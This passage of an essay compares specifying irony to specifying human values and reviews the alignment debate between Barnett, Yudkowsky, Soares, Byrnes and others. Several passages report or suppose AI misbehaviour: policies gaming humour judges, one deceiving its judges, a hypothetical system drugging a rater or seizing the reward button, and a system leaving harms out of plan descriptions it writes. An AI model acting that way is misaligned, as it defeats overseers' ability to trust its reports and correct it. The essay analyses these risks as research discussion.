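Success with irony would show that developers can specify a goal without writing it down, which is part of what specifying human values requires. It would be much weaker evidence that a powerful AI system could pursue such a goal safely. So far, models have succeeded mainly at recognising irony, and training on humour rewards hasn't reliably made a policy funnier.

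As with irony, nobody has a formula for human values. The term here means the things people care about, such as safety, freedom, fairness and variety, and how they weigh them against each other.

### Having a concept, pointing to it and pursuing it

A language model *has* the concept of irony if its internal state differs between ironic and sincere remarks in a way that helps it predict what comes next. Developers can *point to* the concept if they have a prompt, a probe or an output layer that scores irony itself rather than something that accompanies it. A policy *pursues* irony if it chooses its words because they are ironic, even when an easier method would earn the same reward.

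A model can have a concept that nobody has managed to specify. In Veale's experiment, GPT-4o-mini had information about irony that its direct ratings missed. Even when developers specify a concept fairly well, they may still fail to train a policy to pursue it. Lange's judge predicted the crowd's choices better than chance, yet some policies trained with it as the reward ended up giving the same caption for every cartoon.

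A model that accurately predicts what people do is not enough to specify their values. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the extreme example of a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation could predict everything they did, so their values would be in it somewhere, but a programmer who wanted to use those values as a goal would still have to work out which patterns of molecules they were.

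### The case for optimism

In this debate, *alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Wentworth argues that neural networks may make values much easier to find than a molecular simulation would. Networks trained on images often have a single neuron, or a simple direction in their internal state, that responds to trees, although nobody designed it. He thinks this happens because "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information that matters at a distance and drops the rest, such as the position of each molecule in the bark. Such summaries help any predictor with limited computing power. He estimates a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will develop a similarly simple representation of human values.

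People would then train the network further on examples of what they want. The examples are only a proxy for human values, but if the network already has a simple representation of those values, using it may be the easiest way to fit the examples. Wentworth gives this step a 10% to 20% chance of working if the simple representation exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it exists gives 7% to 14%, which is consistent with his overall short-term estimate of about 10%. He halves that estimate for the long term.

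The examples have to be good enough to favour human values over other concepts, but noisy enough that the network doesn't learn how people collected them. He acknowledges that no such middle ground may exist. The examples that Yi and colleagues used to train sarcasm classifiers seem to have missed it, because the classifiers learned the quirks of particular websites and labellers.

A reader made the related objection that a network good at predicting people will also have concepts for what various groups *say* about values, and that these concepts should fit human feedback better than the values themselves do. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if networks learn natural abstractions.

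The evidence on simple representations is mixed. *jdp reviews IABIED*, a 2025 book review, argues that support has grown for the idea that different networks converge on similar representations. But Yao and colleagues found considerably different directions for rhetorical questions in two datasets. "Human values" is a far broader category than "rhetorical question", so expecting a single direction to represent it seems optimistic.

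In 2021, Leo Gao, who led the study of reward model overoptimisation a year later, proposed deliberately looking for human values in a language model. Gao expected to find them there because varied text is hard to predict from word patterns alone. A model that only had to predict encyclopedia articles could perhaps rely on such patterns. Adding tweets would force it to learn a largely separate set, whereas a model of the people who write both could reuse most of what it had learned. With enough variety, modelling the writers becomes more efficient than learning separate patterns for each kind of text.

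*Reward model extraction* would then find the part of the model that represents human values and use it as a reward. Gao suggested fine-tuning on a rough proxy, examining the network's internals, or searching for a prompt that selects the right part. The method is attractive because it could, in principle, recover any consistent target that language can express, even if nobody can formalise it and people's choices don't reveal it.

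Gao gave the idea roughly a 10% chance of working and warned that an extracted reward was not guaranteed to withstand optimisation. The plan was therefore to use the extracted reward as one part of a larger reward, for a system just trustworthy enough to help researchers find a better method. Gao's and Wentworth's estimates are both personal judgements, made before anyone could test the idea on a model as capable as GPT-4.

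Stuart Armstrong's argument concerns a different obstacle, which is that behaviour alone doesn't reveal goals. Somebody who perfectly maximises a reward $R$ acts exactly like somebody who perfectly minimises $-R$:

$$\arg\max_a R(a) = \arg\min_a\,[-R(a)].$$

Observation alone can't show which description is right. The observer also has to make assumptions, for example that people are usually trying to get what they want. Armstrong calls such assumptions *normative assumptions*, and he had shown in earlier work that observations can't supply them.

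The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether this matters in practice, since it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed, but he had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and sometimes failed. When he described both kinds of game to GPT-3, it answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win a match with a large prize, but that in a game with his daughter he probably cared more about encouraging her. Armstrong concluded that language models have learned the missing assumptions from human writing and can supply them when asked.

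Irony poses the same problem on a small scale, since a reader can recognise the traveller's remark as a complaint only by assuming something about what passengers want. Models' success with clear cases of irony therefore supports Armstrong's claim. He added two caveats that matter more for values than for jokes. A word such as "flourishing" must refer to the same things in the world for the model as for people, and the model must extend it to new situations as people would.

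### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger more optimistic. All three were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In one of Yudkowsky's older stories, a device grants wishes literally. Its owner wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the device hurls her out of it. He also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things he didn't think to mention.

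Barnett's claim is about *value specification*, which he defines as providing an explicit function whose judgments of outcomes match those of ordinary people fairly accurately. He explicitly denies claiming that anyone at MIRI expected AI to fail to understand human values. Understanding alone doesn't provide such a function, because a system that understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when people ask, and Barnett thought its answers were approaching an average person's in quality. A developer could soon use such a model as the function, just by asking it whether an outcome was good.

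Barnett thought GPT-4 had made human values look easier to specify, and he cited MIRI's own writing as evidence that this should count as progress. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, he used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room after Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of what a badly specified goal would do. Barnett concluded that MIRI had considered it hard both to specify human values and to make an AI system care about them. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

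Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered to his argument because those values have to end up in a system's *preferences*, and nobody knows how to put even a simple goal there reliably. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful but don't address the main difficulty. Barnett objected that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was answering.

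Much of the exchange was about who had said what years earlier. The disagreements that still matter are about how good a judge of values has to be and whether a trained system would pursue what the judge approves of.

### How good does the judge have to be?

Soares accepted that GPT-4 could handle everyday moral questions, such as what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He denied that such answers identify anything a powerful system could safely optimise. People can reliably approve or reject only outcomes they can assess. A capable system could construct an outcome that looks wonderful to them but isn't, and good answers to ordinary dilemmas don't show how a judge would rate it.

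Barnett answered that this was a higher standard than the older essays implied, because they described the task as capturing a person's judgments. He also argued that GPT-4 could nearly match whatever ability ordinary people have to identify goals worth optimising. Soares replied that people can't identify such goals directly either, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by specifying a process such as "whatever humanity would want after long reflection". He didn't trust a language model's version of that process, because small errors about how people reflect could compound into very different goals.

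Barnett asked for something that people could do but models would not soon be able to do. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 wouldn't invent these indirect approaches when asked what superintelligent machines should do. But he said this would only tangentially test the ability he had in mind, so the result would be weak evidence whether or not his prediction held.

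Better predictions of human approval may not help us specify human values. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses Yudkowsky's argument that raters make predictable mistakes, so the best possible predictor of their ratings will learn those mistakes too. This probably happened when Ziegler and colleagues' summarising policy learned to copy whole sentences.

How much these errors matter depends on how hard a system searches for high scores. Suppose a judge agrees with careful people about all but one in a million possible plans, and the exceptions are terrible plans that it scores above every good one. A system that considers 10,000 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one of these. A system that considers 10 million will find about ten and pick one of them, because they have the highest scores. A test on a few thousand typical plans would almost certainly show perfect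 agreement. GPT-4's good judgment in everyday cases therefore supports Barnett's claim about specification, but it doesn't answer Soares's objection.

Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of dispute in an older discussion on Arbital, a website with articles on AI alignment. He thought toy models might seem to learn a concept perfectly, and he expected to object that the test problems were the same as the training problems. Accuracy on a fixed test set has a similar weakness as a measure of a humour reward.

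### Would a trained system pursue the target?

Even a very good judge is useful only if its judgments control what a system does. One reply to Barnett pointed out that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short specification of human values, though nobody thinks it solves alignment. Bensinger asked for concrete ways better language understanding would help people control a superintelligence. Another participant answered that a language model would be a far better adviser than a stranger on the phone, because a system could consult it about every decision, quickly and with the full context. That is a good reason to expect better advice, but a system could still ignore the advice.

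In a later exchange, Barnett argued that developers could connect the value function to an AI system directly, so the system would only have to care about the function's output. Yudkowsky answered that the function has to exist physically somewhere, and that if it is a person pressing a button, a capable system could get a higher output by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. Barnett expected supervisors to remain in control, because evaluating work tends to be easier than producing it and other AI tools can help with monitoring.

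Experiments with creative writing give mixed support to that expectation. Most people find it easier to recognise a good joke than to write one. But one of Liu and colleagues' best-scoring policies learned to deceive its judges.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, concedes that nobody needs to list every human desire, since a system could in principle care about whatever people are trying to do. However, Yudkowsky and Soares consider current training methods far too crude for that. A system that cared about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including somebody's wish to destroy humanity, or it might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. A current language model would presumably reject both readings if asked, but Yudkowsky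 and Soares worry that a system's preferences could reflect a different reading from the one it gives in its answers.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave people tastes that nobody could have predicted from natural selection. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution can change only genes, while gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably agree, and in that sense "you do get what you train for".

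Barnett and colleagues also complain that no evidence seems to count against the theory, because its defenders can always say that a friendly model might be pretending. That is a fair criticism of any theory that makes predictions only about systems that don't exist yet. But the humour experiments show that "what you train for" is ambiguous. Lange wanted funny captions but rewarded the judge's score, and the policy learned to get high scores. Barnett and colleagues do list reward hacking among the plausible risks, but they expect developers to keep fixing such problems as they appear. They say this is how models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

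*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a reason why today's friendly models may be poor evidence about later ones. Byrnes thinks that current language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating human writing, and that their friendliness comes from the same imitation. In his hypothetical example, the chance of a model producing a difficult proof rises from one in $10^{50}$ before any training to 0.1% after pretraining, and human feedback then raises it only to 1%. A learned reward can work well in such a minor role, especially when a KL penalty limits how much the model changes.

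Byrnes expects a future type of AI to get its abilities from reinforcement learning instead, so the reward would have to shape its behaviour from scratch. When current models optimise too hard against a learned reward, they produce harmless nonsense such as "bean bean bean". Byrnes argues that a more powerful learner could exploit the same flaws by competently pursuing strange goals. A reward based on what a judge can see can also reward undetected bad behaviour as much as good behaviour.

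Byrnes's alternative is a reward written as readable code. Unlike the rule that nobody could write for irony, this code would describe basic drives, not finished judgments. He thinks the human genome produces compassion and a wish to follow norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and that people then learn their values from these drives. He says nobody yet knows how to write those lines for an AI system.

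Byrnes's forecast is hard to test because it mostly concerns a type of AI that nobody has built. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he still put a high probability on catastrophe, although the interviewer had been struck by how capable and friendly a new coding agent was. He does claim that ordinary language models should become less trustworthy as reinforcement learning supplies more of their ability.

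Other recent writers combine parts of both positions. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) takes some hope from models learning human concepts such as honesty very early in training, but notes that a system can understand such a concept without being motivated by it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, nonetheless describes most current language models as pretty well aligned.

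### What carries over from irony

Nobody needs a written rule to specify irony or human values. Kwon and colleagues' "polite" negotiators and Zhou and colleagues' caption judge both learned from people's judgments rather than from a definition. "Kind" and "fair" are no easier to define than "funny", and there is no obvious reason a model couldn't learn them the same way.

Learning from text probably works even better for values, because people seldom explain their irony but often explain their moral judgments, in arguments, apologies, court rulings and advice columns. Irony is also a hard test of whether a model can understand more than literal meaning. A model that understands the traveller's complaint is unlikely to misread Mickey's instruction as a request to flood the room. If it flooded the room anyway, the cause would be something other than misreading the request.

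The failures may carry over to human values more readily than the successes. If a model trained to score jokes gives high scores to repeated words, one trained to score outcomes could also misjudge some of them. However, most of the policies in the humour experiments were small, and stronger models might have avoided the crudest failures.

People disagree about values as well as humour, and the disagreement is a bigger problem for values. Gao's proposal was for *consistent* targets, and people's tastes in jokes aren't consistent with one another. A developer can handle this for jokes by specifying an audience, since nobody else has to listen. But a powerful system's decisions would also affect people outside the group whose values it had learned.

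### Where the comparison breaks down

An audience's reaction comes close to defining what is funny for that audience. If the queue laughs at the traveller's remark, no later discovery will show that it wasn't funny to them. But people can sincerely approve of a plan that turns out to hurt them. Even a perfect predictor of approval could therefore give a disastrous plan a high score, whereas a perfect predictor of laughter would be a reasonable measure of humour once developers had removed cues such as "Haha!".

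Mistakes about irony also do little harm. A bad remark wastes a few seconds, and the developer can change the reward and train again. Barnett and colleagues rely on this kind of repeated fixing, which works as long as people survive each failure and notice it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, so it repeats the same "best" day forever and nobody can opt out. They don't consider this outcome likely, but Raychev and colleagues' policy with one favourite opening line was a small version of it, in which readers could put down a dull story.

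New ironic remarks mostly resemble old ones, since people have long written complaints about delays and bad weather. But some of the choices that worry people about advanced AI, such as whether to copy human minds or redesign human nature, have hardly any precedent. People have written opinions about these choices but have almost no experience of them, so a model would have to extend its concepts much further than any test of irony requires.

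A judge of irony can usually score a remark from the text alone, because the text includes both the remark and its setting. A policy can exploit quirks in the judge, but it can't hide the information the judge needs. A judge of a plan has only a description, and most of what matters happens later and elsewhere. If the system being judged also writes the description, it can raise its score by leaving out the harm. Even a judge that understood human values perfectly could then approve the plan.
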